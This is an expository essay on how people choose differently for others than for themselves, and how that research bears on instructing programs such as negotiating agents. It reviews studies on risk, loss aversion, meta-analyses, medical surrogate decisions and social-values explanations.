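# Choosing for others, choosing at a distance, and instructing machines

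## Who decides, who is affected and who acts

Self-other decision making is the study of how people choose for someone else and how those choices differ from the ones they make for themselves. The first experiments are more than fifty years old. The central claim of construal level theory, a separate body of research, is that people think more abstractly about whatever seems distant. Both seem like plausible explanations for a newer observation, that people who instruct a machine to act for them often ask for something other than what they would have done themselves. Whether they do explain it depends on what changes when people use a machine, and usually several things change at once.

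Ruth has $20 to divide between herself and a stranger, and she keeps whatever she does not give away. She could choose a split now. She could choose a split on behalf of a friend, who would keep whatever Ruth does not give to the stranger. She could decide today how she will divide another $20 that arrives next month. Or she could tell a program how to divide the money and let it carry out the split.

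When Ruth splits the money for a friend, she still decides, but a generous split now costs her friend money and costs her nothing. Her choice affects the stranger in every version, so this one differs because she is choosing on her friend's behalf instead of her own.

A person who settles next month's split today changes when she fixes the choice. She can also commit just a minute before acting, as players in many experiments do, so an advance choice need not involve much distance in time.

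The program changes who carries out the act. It also changes the timing, because Ruth has to give the program its instructions before it runs. And it may change a fourth feature, the scope of the choice. If Ruth does not know the sum in advance, or if the stranger can haggle, she has to write a rule that covers many cases instead of naming one split.

*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) covers both kinds of instruction, the single answer and the rule. People in its experiments bargained either directly or through a simple program. In the first experiment, those using the program entered a single offer. In the second, they stated for every possible offer, from 0 to 20 lottery tickets, whether the program should accept it. They therefore gave 21 answers, while someone playing directly gave one, when the situation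 arose. Economists have long used the same procedure without machines and call it the strategy method, in which a player states in advance a response to every situation that could come up. A third experiment added a group who answered this way with no program acting for them. Without such a group, a comparison between direct play and a programmed agent cannot show whether a difference comes from the machine, the timing of the decision or the use of a rule.

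Machines also differ in how much they leave to the principal, the person who instructs them and whose interests they serve. The agents in the first two experiments had almost no autonomy and did exactly what their principals had entered. An agent with a looser instruction ("get a good price") has to work out the rest, so its actions no longer show exactly what its principal wanted. In both cases, the principal usually gives up the chance to step in. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, describe principals who control some of what their agents will do and are then "out of the loop". They suggest that this can be useful because it prevents the principal from giving in to temptation halfway through.

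Some everyday cases sort as follows.

| Case | Who bears the outcome | Who carries out the act | When the decider commits | One case or a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter chooses treatment for her unconscious father | The father | The medical team | When the need arises | One case |
| A friend gives advice about a job offer | The person who asked | The person who asked | The adviser commits nobody | Usually one case |
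| A fund manager invests clients' savings | Mainly the clients | The manager | Trade by trade | Many cases, within a mandate |
| A standing order pays the rent | The account holder | The bank | In advance | A rule that repeats one payment |
| A program negotiates a sale for a firm | The firm | The program | In advance | A rule for many possible offers |

Programs of the last kind are already in use. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that agents made by Pactum, a negotiating software company, bargain with human vendors for Walmart and close deals in days, where people took weeks or months. De Melo and colleagues built a laboratory version for their fourth experiment. Participants negotiated the price, warranty and financing for a consignment of mobile phones they were selling. Those who used an agent trained it by responding to three sample offers for each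 of seven rounds, and the experimenters told them that the agent would work out from these examples what to do in any other situation.

### Instructing a machine and choosing for someone else

The daughter and the fund manager make decisions that affect other people, while the account holder and the firm live with the results of their own decisions. This difference is easy to miss because in all four cases somebody acts "on behalf of" somebody else.

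Research on self-other differences covers fewer cases than its name suggests. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, define a surrogate decision as one in which a decision-maker chooses for a recipient who has no say. They exclude advice, where the recipient still decides, and studies in which people only predict what someone else would choose. The firm with its negotiating program also falls outside the definition, because there is no recipient apart from the party that wrote the instructions.

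Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making*, describe four perspectives that the daughter might take. She can try to work out what her father would have wanted, which American law expects of next of kin and calls substituted judgment. She can ask what she would want if she were in his place. She can choose what she thinks is best for him, whatever his wishes. British law asks for a choice in the patient's best interest when his wishes are unknown or unreasonable, though it still requires some thought for his values. Finally, she can choose what suits her. Tunney and Ziegler write that someone who does only this "fails to be a surrogate".

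When Ruth programs an agent to divide her own money, she is only instructing a machine. People may take more or less risk for others because they misjudge what others want, or because somebody else's loss frightens them less than their own. Neither reason applies to Ruth, since she doesn't have to guess another person's wishes and any loss will be hers. So a finding that people choose differently for others is not by itself a reason to expect them to choose differently when they instruct machines on their own behalf.

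A person who instructs a machine is in the same position as a client who hires a fund manager. Only the manager chooses for someone else, and the machine now does the manager's job. The usual comparison with human go-betweens therefore puts the self-other difference in the wrong place. Whatever managers feel about other people's money, it is not obvious that the machine feels it too.

The link could still be defended in two ways. First, Ruth's future self might count as another person. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy in which people treated their future selves much as they treated others. That could matter for an instruction about next year's pension payments, but it seems a stretch for a participant who programs an agent a few minutes before the game begins. Second, a machine might make the stranger on the other side seem further away, and people might then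 care less about being fair to that stranger. This is a reasonable hypothesis about psychological distance, but it concerns the distance between Ruth and her counterpart, whereas a surrogate's distance is from the person she is deciding for. The two kinds of distance could easily have opposing effects.

The findings on surrogates apply directly when a person writes instructions for a machine that will serve somebody else. An engineer who decides how a car should behave when it carries other people's families is choosing for others.

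### Four games

Most of the experiments use games with small stakes and strict rules. Suppose two players have $10 to share, and the first, the proposer, offers $3 to the second, the responder. Three of the games differ only in what the responder can do about the offer.

| Game | If the responder accepts | If the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Proposer $7, responder $3 | Both get nothing |
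| Impunity | Proposer $7, responder $3 | Proposer $7, responder nothing |
| Dictator | Proposer $7, responder $3 (no answer needed) | The responder cannot refuse |

In the ultimatum game, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders usually turn down offers of around 20 percent. Most dictators give something. If both players cared only about money, the responder in the first two games would instead accept any offer above zero, a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible, and a dictator would give nothing.

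A high offer in the ultimatum game is hard to interpret, however, because the proposer may think an even split is fair or may only fear a refusal. The impunity game removes that fear because a refusal costs the proposer nothing. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, ran both games online with a pie of only 10 cents. Offers averaged 4.82 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.81 in the impunity game, and the share of proposers who offered an even split fell from 84 to 61 percent. In their version of the impunity game, the proposer never learns of a refusal, so the proposer's choice is strategically the same as a dictator's. Being generous costs little when the pie is so small, but De Melo and colleagues found the same pattern when players divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. Proposers offered a smaller share of the total in both games, averaging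 8.27 tickets in the ultimatum game and 5.34 in the impunity game.

Refusals in the impunity game are odder than the offers, because a responder who refuses gives up money, does the proposer no harm and makes the split more unequal. Yet *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) found that 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers in this game, and that a similar share refused even when the proposer would never know. In the ultimatum game, 60 to 70 percent refused. Other experimenters have found refusals in the impunity game to be rare. The disagreement matters here because a responder who programs an agent has to decide whether to refuse unfair offers before she has seen one that might annoy her.

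In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, and each can help the other by giving something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each must either keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each player values their own cap at $1 and the other player's at $2. The payoffs are then as follows, with Bill's first.

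| | Rose hands hers over | Rose keeps hers |
|---|---|---|
| Bill hands his over | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| Bill keeps his | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

Bill and Rose each end up a dollar better off by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does. So if both look after themselves, they get $1 each, when they could have had $2 each by handing their caps over. Game theorists call handing over the cap cooperation and keeping it defection. Any game has the same structure if a lone defector gets the most, followed by players who both cooperate, players who both defect, and a lone cooperator, whatever the sums.

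### Effect sizes and missing studies

Researchers often report the difference between two groups as an effect size called *d*. They subtract one group's mean from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This lets readers compare results measured in lottery tickets with results measured in dollars. In the first experiment by de Melo and colleagues, people who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.22 tickets and people who played directly offered 6.39. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 tickets, so *d* is roughly 0.3. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If offers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62 percent of direct players offered less than the average programmer, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

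A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question. The analyst converts each result to a common scale, either *d* or *g*, a version of *d* that corrects for small samples, and then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Batteux and colleagues pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants in this way. A good meta-analysis also checks whether the results differ between kinds of study, such as those on medical and financial choices, because two real but opposite effects can average out to nearly zero.

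The average will mislead if the studies behind it are a lopsided selection, and they often are, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. This publication bias does the most damage with small studies, which reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect. Analysts look for signs of it in a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its standard error. Precise studies should cluster near the true value, with imprecise ones scattered evenly on both sides. A gap on one side suggests that some results were not published.

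Batteux and colleagues searched for unpublished work, which supplied 27 of their 78 effect sizes. They then ran two standard checks for publication bias. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing, gave an estimate of ten, while Egger's regression showed no significant asymmetry. They concluded that bias had probably not affected their overall result. That may well be right, but the two checks gave conflicting results on the same data, so neither is strong evidence. Registered reports address the problem earlier, because a journal reviews and accepts a study's plan before anyone collects the data, so a dull result can be published as easily as an exciting one.

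## How much risk people take for others

Suppose someone offers Ruth a bet on a coin toss. She wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet earns her $1 on average, but many people would refuse it because losing $10 would bother them more than winning $12 would please them. This tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size is called loss aversion.

If Ruth counts a loss λ times as heavily as a gain, the bet is worth

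½ × 12 − ½ × λ × 10 = 6 − 5λ

to her. When losses count double, that comes to −4, and she turns the bet down. When losses count only 1.1 times, it comes to +0.5, and she takes it. Now suppose she is deciding whether a friend should take the bet, and the friend will keep the winnings or pay the $10. If Ruth counts her own losses double but her friend's only 1.1 times, she will accept for her friend a bet that she would refuse for herself.

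Risk aversion can appear even when nobody stands to lose anything. A person is risk averse if she prefers a sure sum to a gamble that would pay more on average. Agranov, Echenique and Saito measured this in 267 American adults in *I Choose For You* (2026). Their median participant valued an even chance of $18.50 at $9, close to its average payoff of $9.25. But the median participant valued an 80 percent chance of $19.50 at only $10, although it pays $15.60 on average.

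The distinction matters because a change in loss aversion affects only some choices. If Ruth must either lose $5 for certain or toss a coin to lose $10 or nothing, both options are worth −5λ to her, where λ is the weight she gives to losses. Counting losses less heavily improves both options equally, so her choice stays the same. In this simple version, weaker loss aversion makes people bolder only when a gamble mixes gains with losses. Many studies of self-other differences compare gains with losses but leave out mixed gambles, so they don't test whether people are less loss averse when choosing for others.

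### Evidence for weaker loss aversion

Polman's *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (2012) reports eight studies testing the prediction that people are less loss averse when they choose for someone else. One study used choices without risk, where loss aversion can still appear, for instance when people want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Two used gambles, and the other five dealt with social matters such as status and being liked. Participants who chose for others were significantly less loss averse in all three settings. This range is a strength, though only the two gambling studies resemble Ruth's coin toss.

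Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013), in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, ran a large experiment with a random sample of the Danish population and real money at stake. On average, participants took as much risk for others as for themselves when the gambles excluded losses, but took more risk for others when losses were possible.

Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model of choice to the data to find out which part of people's preferences had changed. Gambles without losses show how people feel about uncertain gains, so any remaining difference in their behaviour in the mixed gambles can be attributed to the weight they put on losses. They put less weight on losses when their choices affected other people. The study used a random national sample and real payments, which makes it better evidence than most experiments in the field, and the result is what the coin toss would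 lead one to expect. However, other researchers have often failed to find the same effect.

### Two meta-analyses

Batteux and colleagues pooled 49 studies and found that, on average, people took almost exactly as much risk for others as for themselves. The average difference was *g* = 0.009 (95 percent confidence interval −0.092 to 0.109), where positive numbers mean more risk for others. They had expected an average near zero because earlier studies of relationships and of medicine showed opposite effects, so they also sorted the results by domain and by frame (whether the options involved gains, losses or both).

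| Kind of choice | Effects | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Money, all choices | 54 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Money, gains only | 24 | 0.16 | −0.003 to 0.33 |
| Money, gains with a possible loss | 18 | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.16 |
| Money, losses only | 12 | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |

The relationship result is the largest, but it may be specific to the scenarios used. All the studies behind it used or adapted the same set, which covered decisions such as whether to start a relationship or take one further. The medical result has broader evidence behind it, although it shrinks to about −0.19 after a trim-and-fill correction for an estimated four missing studies.

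Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found a different average. According to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025), the overall estimate was *d* = 0.10, meaning that people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves. Mayiwar also cites much larger effects in the opposite direction from the same meta-analysis, between −0.66 and −0.78, for hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, where people were considerably more cautious for others.

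The two overall averages are closer than they look, because an effect of 0.10 lies inside the interval that Batteux and colleagues found. Even if both estimates were exact, the mix of studies alone could produce the gap between them. Money accounts for 54 of the 78 effects in Batteux and colleagues' analysis. The same results average about 0.02 when money, medicine and relationships are weighted by their number of effects, and 0.10 when the three are weighted equally. The mix may not be the actual explanation, but the average depends on it so much that neither overall figure is a good guide to what people will do in a particular case.

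The mix depends on which studies the analysts included. Batteux and colleagues excluded studies of advice, studies that asked for ratings of options, and studies that paid participants for the choices they made for themselves but used imaginary rewards for the choices they made for others. In that last group, people might gamble differently for a stranger only because no real reward was at stake, and a meta-analysis would count this as a difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. The team also excluded medical and relationship studies that converted outcomes into cash, since participants might have treated those as decisions about money.

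Their analysis found no detectable difference between real and hypothetical choices. After adjusting for domain, frame and other features, they estimated the difference at 0.04, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.33, so they could have missed a difference as large as most of the effects in this field. Every study with real outcomes was about money. The relationship and medical studies were all hypothetical, and their results went in opposite directions. Hypothetical stakes alone therefore cannot explain why people are sometimes bolder and sometimes more cautious for others, but these studies don't show whether people would be as cautious with a real patient.

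Two of Batteux and colleagues' narrower claims about medical choices are weaker than they appear. They write that people take less risk for someone close to them than for a stranger, but their estimates are −0.26 for close others and −0.32 for strangers, which if anything suggests the opposite. They also report a self-other difference for losses (−0.30) but not for gains (−0.20). In each comparison, one average was statistically significant and the other was not, partly because the latter came from fewer studies. That doesn't show that the two averages differ. The contrast between gains and losses in financial choices is better supported, because they compared the two directly and found a gap of 0.45 (*p* = .004).

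### Choices about money

If people were generally less loss averse for others, they would take more risk for them in financial gambles that mix gains with losses. The 18 effects of this kind in Batteux and colleagues' analysis average −0.02, and the interval rules out anything much above 0.16. Andersson and colleagues may still be right about their own gambles, because many of the other studies used investment tasks, which differ from simple bets. But the average makes a sizeable general effect unlikely.

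Other results go in the opposite direction. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes the abstract of an earlier meta-analysis by Atanasov, which covered only studies from before 2012. Where losses were possible, people were more cautious for others than for themselves, by *d* = 0.33 over 14 effects. Where only gains were possible, there was no significant difference. These findings probably don't contradict the Danish experiment. Atanasov combined medical with financial choices, and Batteux and colleagues note that he found extra caution for others in medical contexts and no difference elsewhere. Illness involves possible losses, so the medical choices may largely explain his result for losses.

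A small experiment found the opposite effect on loss aversion to the one estimated in Denmark, and this conflict is harder to explain away. Its 57 participants made risky choices about money for themselves, for another person, and for both together. Half were paired with a stranger of the same sex and half with a close friend. People were both more risk averse and more loss averse when another person was involved than when they chose for themselves alone. Those who chose for friends came closer to ignoring risk than those who chose for strangers, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, that comparison is fragile.

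The evidence is a little more consistent when every outcome is a loss. People tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss, and they seem to do so less for others. In Zhang and colleagues' *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, 57 people chose both for themselves and for someone else. Over losses, they picked the risky option 64 percent of the time for themselves and 55 percent for the other person. Over gains, the pattern reversed, with 42 percent for themselves and 47 percent for the other person. In both cases, choices for others were closer to indifference about risk. Batteux and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected emotions to be weaker when the outcome is someone else's. Their financial results show the same pattern, although the result for gains narrowly misses significance (*p* = .054).

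Results for gains conflict more clearly. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* (*Experimental Psychology*, 2018) reports two studies in which people were more cautious over gains when choosing for others than for themselves, but no different over losses. The extra caution disappeared when both options were risky, which suggests that people were drawn to the sure gain itself, perhaps because they could expect credit for it and no blame.

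Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that participants choosing between possible gains were more cautious for others than for themselves, but only when they had to learn the odds from experience. The difference disappeared when the experimenters also described the odds. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020), in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, found that significantly fewer people took high risks with other people's money than with their own. *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* found no difference in risk-taking whether the outcome belonged to the participant, to someone else or to both.

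Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the experiments, but part of it is probably noise. Among the financial studies that Batteux and colleagues pooled, the results varied less than chance alone would normally produce (*p* = .999 for the test of extra variation). That is odd and may mean that the analysis overstated how imprecise the studies were, but it gives no sign that the studies were measuring very different effects. When the true difference is small, some experiments will find significant caution, others significant boldness, and many no significant difference.

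### When the choice costs the chooser something

Within a single group of people, the amount of risk they take for others does depend on whether the choice affects their own money. In most of these experiments it doesn't, so a participant who does not care about the stranger can click anything, and the experimenters will record her clicks as a preference about risk. Agranov and colleagues designed a test in which participants must weigh their choices for the stranger against their own money.

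Agranov and colleagues first found a sure sum and a gamble that a participant liked equally for herself, such as $9 for certain and an even chance of $18.50. For one of their lists, they multiplied both amounts by 1.5, so that a stranger could receive either $13.50 for certain or an even chance of $27.75. They then measured how much money the participant would have to get for herself before she preferred it to the stranger getting the sure $13.50 and, separately, how much before she preferred it to the stranger getting the gamble. If the first amount is higher, she is more risk averse for the stranger than for herself.

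The same people also took a version of the usual test, in which they compared a gamble for the stranger with a sure sum for the stranger, at no cost to themselves. With an even chance of winning, 60 percent of participants in this test were more risk averse for themselves than for the stranger, and 27 percent were more risk averse for the stranger. When the choices cost them money, the pattern reversed, with 24 percent more risk averse for themselves and 45 percent for the stranger. The reversal was milder with an 80 percent chance of winning.

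Selfishness explains less of this than one might think. About a fifth of participants preferred almost any sum for themselves to almost any sum for the stranger, and Agranov and colleagues excluded them from the costly comparison. Excluding the same people from the costless comparison barely changed its results.

Agranov and colleagues trusted the costly method more, partly because its results were more consistent across tasks and partly because it better predicted answers to a question they had held back. But that question, like the costly method, asked people to weigh money for themselves against a gamble for the stranger, so the method should do well on it.

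A more basic problem is that the costly method can classify a selfish participant as risk averse on the stranger's behalf. Agranov and colleagues mention work by Exley, who found in 2016 that people use risk as an excuse to be selfish and are less willing to give to a charity when the gift might come to nothing. A participant who thinks this way will put a low price on the stranger's gamble because its riskiness gives her a reason to keep the money. The stranger's sums were also larger than her own, which would add to the apparent caution if people become more cautious with larger amounts.

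The costly test may therefore measure how generous people are with risky gifts as much as how much risk they want others to bear. In the costless test, participants have no reason to answer carefully unless they care about the stranger. A fund manager who earns a fixed fee is closer to the costless case, while parents who pay into a child's savings account are closer to the costly one. The results give no reason to expect that the manager and the parents will both take more risk, or both take less, than they would with their own money.

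### Professionals

Most participants in this research are students or other laypeople, who rarely make serious decisions for strangers. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, most of them from workplaces where deciding for others is part of the job. He preregistered the experiments, which means he fixed his hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

He adapted a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 600 people face a deadly disease. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people will die for certain, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody will die. The outcomes are identical, but people are more willing to gamble when they read about deaths.

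Mayiwar's versions dealt with pensions, layoffs and pay. Participants decided either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and all saw both wordings. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

| Participants | Decision | Number | Average for self | Average for other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | Pension investment | 271 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
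| Mainly leaders in local government | Layoffs | 237 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Mainly leaders at a hospital | Layoffs | 239 | 4.28 | 4.27 |
| Employees and leaders from many organisations | Salary negotiation | 590 | 3.47 | 3.42 |

None of these differences was significant. The largest, among the financial advisers, had a *d* of about 0.15. The wording of the problem had its usual effect in all four experiments, with averages 0.3 to 0.4 points higher when outcomes were described as losses, so participants were evidently paying attention to the scenarios. This effect was much the same whether they were deciding for themselves or for someone else.

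One result supports the "almost" in Mayiwar's title. When he analyzed only which option people picked, not how strongly they preferred it, the financial advisers chose the risky pension plan significantly less often for clients than for themselves. None of the other three experiments showed this difference.

The null results are better evidence against large effects than against small ones. Each of the first three experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of just under 0.4, and the fourth had the same chance of detecting 0.25. They would almost certainly have detected effects like the −0.66 to −0.78 that Polman and Wu found in high-stakes scenarios, so the null results greatly weaken the idea that people become much more cautious for others whenever the stakes sound serious. But an experiment would need around 3,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting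 a difference of 0.10, more than twice as many as Mayiwar had in all four together.

His results also have little bearing on the original claim about loss aversion, because the two wordings describe the same outcomes and neither requires anyone to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, as Ruth does when she considers the coin toss. Researchers often use "loss aversion" for both the effect of wording and the extra weight people give to losses, as Mayiwar does when he introduces his experiments. But a person could count her friend's losses at 1.1 instead of 2 and still respond to the wording of the disease problem just as she would for herself.

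### Which claims about direction hold up

People are neither reliably reckless nor reliably careful with what belongs to others, though both generalisations are popular. The best-supported claim about direction is that people choose more cautiously for others in medical scenarios, which Batteux and colleagues and Atanasov both found in their meta-analyses. The effect is probably small, and it concerns imaginary patients. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, studied the related case of physical safety, where most people also approve of caution. In relationships, people seem more willing to take risks for a friend than for themselves, but it would be unwise to extend that finding to other social risks until someone tests different scenarios.

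When money is at stake, people don't consistently take more or less risk for others than for themselves. Andersson and colleagues' experiment deserves considerable weight, and weaker loss aversion may well explain their participants' choices, but weaker loss aversion has not proved to be a general rule for gambles that mix gains and losses. There is somewhat more evidence that people gamble less to avoid losses when they choose for others, although the *Experimental Psychology* studies and Mayiwar found no such difference. For gains, the difference can depend on whether the chooser has to pay.

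People don't consistently become more cautious or bolder when they choose for others, so it is hard to use this research to predict anything about machines. This is true even when somebody writes instructions for a program that will handle other people's money, the case where the research applies most directly. Researchers also know very little about large sums. In all but one of the financial studies that Batteux and colleagues collected, the amounts had two or three digits, and participants who received real payments usually took home less than ten dollars, pounds or euros.

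## Why choices for others differ from choices for oneself

Medical choices can help explain the difference, because researchers have put the same decision to people in several roles. Suppose Ruth must decide whether to accept a new treatment for a new strain of flu, either for herself, for a patient if she is a doctor, or for her child. The flu kills 10 in every 100 people who catch it. The treatment cuts deaths from flu to 5 in 100, but the treatment itself kills 1 and permanently paralyses another 4, usually in the legs. Total deaths therefore fall from 10 to 6 in 100, so the treatment replaces four deaths with four cases of paralysis. It also halves the number of people who need a hospital bed.

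In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) asked 698 American primary care doctors to decide on a treatment for flu, either for themselves or for a patient. Of those who imagined having the flu themselves, 62.9 percent turned the treatment down, while 48.5 percent of those advising a patient recommended turning it down. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the 14-point gap suggests that at least about one doctor in seven would have answered differently in the other role.

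Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found a similar gap in 2006 among 2,399 members of the public. Each participant imagined being in one of four roles and considered a vaccine against a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. Both were less risky than doing nothing.

| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent deciding for a child | 57% | 72% |
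| Physician treating one patient | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director writing guidelines | 63% | 68% |

The researchers attributed the refusals to omission bias. According to Patient Care, they think many people accept a higher risk of death to avoid having "caused" harm by choosing a treatment. People did this less often when they imagined choosing for somebody else, even if they had no medical training.

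Whether recommending the flu treatment counts as caution depends on which outcome one fears. A doctor who recommends it exposes her patient to a risk of paralysis that she might refuse for herself. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney conclude from the medical studies, in *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money are at stake?*, that people try harder to avoid a risk of death for others than for themselves, even when the other person's quality of life suffers.

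### Weaker feelings about someone else's outcome

Ruth may fear paralysis less when the risk is a patient's rather than her own. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that nearly all theories of risky choice describe a calculation from how desirable and how likely each outcome is, which leaves little room for fear. If fear does drive choices, and people cannot fully feel it on someone else's behalf (a shortfall psychologists call an empathy gap), then fear should affect their choices for others less. The gap should lead people to take more risks for others where they are timid for themselves, and fewer where they are reckless. It should also shrink when the other person is easy to imagine.

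In *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, Hsee and Weber (1997) asked 99 students at the University of Chicago to choose between options such as $1,000 for certain and a coin toss for $2,000. The students also predicted what another American student would choose. Hsee and Weber scored the answers from 1 to 8, where 4.5 meant indifference to risk. The students' own choices were well below 4.5, and their predictions for others were much closer to it, whether the money was a lottery prize or a fine. In a second experiment, in a college dining hall, some of the 159 participants made predictions about students in general and others about whoever was sitting nearest. The gap vanished when the prediction was about the person sitting nearest, who was more vivid to participants than students in general.

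The Chicago students were cautious about fines as well as prizes, so their predictions could mean that they thought others were either more neutral about risk or simply more daring. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, found evidence for the first explanation. When people like to gamble, they expect others to like it too, but substantially less.

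The participants in these experiments made predictions and did not choose anything for another person. Feelings don't always weaken when people imagine choosing for someone else. In the 2006 study, participants who imagined being a doctor or a parent reported stronger emotions than those who imagined being the patient, and participants with stronger emotions were more likely to choose treatment. Zikmund-Fisher guessed in Infection Control Today that people find it easier to picture making a wrenching decision for someone else than to picture themselves in a situation that doesn't exist.

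Ubel explained his doctors' answers in the opposite way, saying in Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011) that doctors giving advice "can push aside any emotions that would lead them astray". Real doctors may well be more detached than members of the public imagining the job, so both explanations could be right. But Mayiwar also asked his Norwegian professionals how aroused they had felt and how far they had relied on intuition, and found no difference between those deciding for themselves and those deciding for others. The empathy gap may help to explain small gambles on behalf of strangers, where the pattern of choices partly fits it, but it is a poor explanation for what people choose for patients and children.

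### What other people approve of

Ruth may instead do what people generally think one ought to do, which is to save the life, without weighing up the flu treatment for her patient at all. This is the idea behind social values theory, which Stone and Allgaier proposed in 2008. In this theory, people mostly follow the norm when they decide for others, whereas social approval is only one of many things they consider when they decide for themselves.

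Stone and Allgaier compared choices about money with choices about relationships. They found that people approve of risk-taking in minor romantic matters, such as approaching someone attractive, but not in money matters or major relationship decisions. People typically take more risk for others than for themselves only in the minor romantic matters. This could also happen if people were simply braver when choosing for others, so Stone and colleagues looked for situations in which people approve of caution. If approval guides choices for others, people should take less risk for others than for themselves in those situations.

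Stone and colleagues first asked 309 students how they would behave in various situations and how their "ideal self" would behave. When physical safety was at stake, the students said that they would take the risk 43.2 percent of the time but that their ideal selves would do so only 29.8 percent of the time. In romantic situations, they said that they would take the risk 33.9 percent of the time and that their ideal selves would do so 63.1 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the situations with the clearest differences to 270 other students.

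As the researchers had expected, students took fewer safety risks for a friend than for themselves (18.0 percent against 30.5 percent) but more romantic risks (77.2 percent against 54.9 percent). Almost half would have kept their own seat on a plane beside a passenger with flu, but only 16 percent would have left a friend there. Across the twelve situations, stronger social approval was associated with a larger self-other difference (a partial correlation of 0.69).

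This is hard to reconcile with the empathy gap. If people feel their own fears more strongly than a friend's, they should be more careful when choosing for themselves, both at a party and when putting up a heavy shelf. But 23 percent would have put up an overly heavy shelf themselves, while only 11 percent would have told a friend to do it.

The experiment's design favoured the theory in two ways. Stone and colleagues chose situations with a clear social value, so we can't tell from the results how often such situations come up. The friend in each scenario had also asked the participant to decide, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who asks may be looking for support in doing the proper thing.

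Social values theory is less convincing when nobody has measured the norm beforehand, because one can always infer a norm from the choices and then use it to explain them. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, which studied attitudes to an intensive cancer therapy with a 1 percent chance of benefit, is a hard case for the theory. Among healthy laypeople, 10 percent would have accepted the therapy for themselves and 21 percent would have recommended it to patients. Among physicians, 7 percent would have accepted it and 3 percent would have recommended it. Perhaps doctors disapprove of treatments that are unlikely to work and laypeople disapprove of giving up, but researchers would have to measure those norms before they could count as evidence for the theory.

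### Responsibility and blame

If Ruth refuses the treatment for a patient who then dies, the family may sue her, a risk she doesn't face when she refuses it for herself. Stone and colleagues suggest that fear of blame is one reason people follow norms when they choose for others, much as a baseball manager "follows the book" so that he won't be blamed for a defeat. Blame and social approval would then lead to the same choices in most cases. To separate their effects, researchers have to vary how responsible the chooser is while keeping the type of decision the same.

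A few experiments have varied whether people are held accountable for the choices they make for others. Batteux and colleagues describe one by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with another person's investment than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. Too few studies varied accountability for Batteux and colleagues to include it in their meta-analysis.

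Responsibility should also matter more when more is at stake, and the same team tested this in experiments with large sums. In the first, 120 British adults chose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average payoff, both for themselves and for a stranger. The amounts were imaginary and ranged from £5 to £100 for half the participants and from £50,000 to £1,000,000 for the rest. Participants gambled 34 percent of the time for the stranger and 29 percent for themselves, and the large amounts did not make them more careful for the stranger.

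The second experiment had 276 participants and bonuses of up to £15 that depended on some of the choices. This time people took more risks for others than for themselves when the sums were larger (*d* = 0.25), but not when they were smaller. When Batteux and colleagues combined the two experiments, they found that people took more risks for others over gains (*d* = 0.27) but not over losses (*d* = 0.05). This also fits poorly with social values theory, since Stone and Allgaier had found that people didn't particularly approve of taking risks with money.

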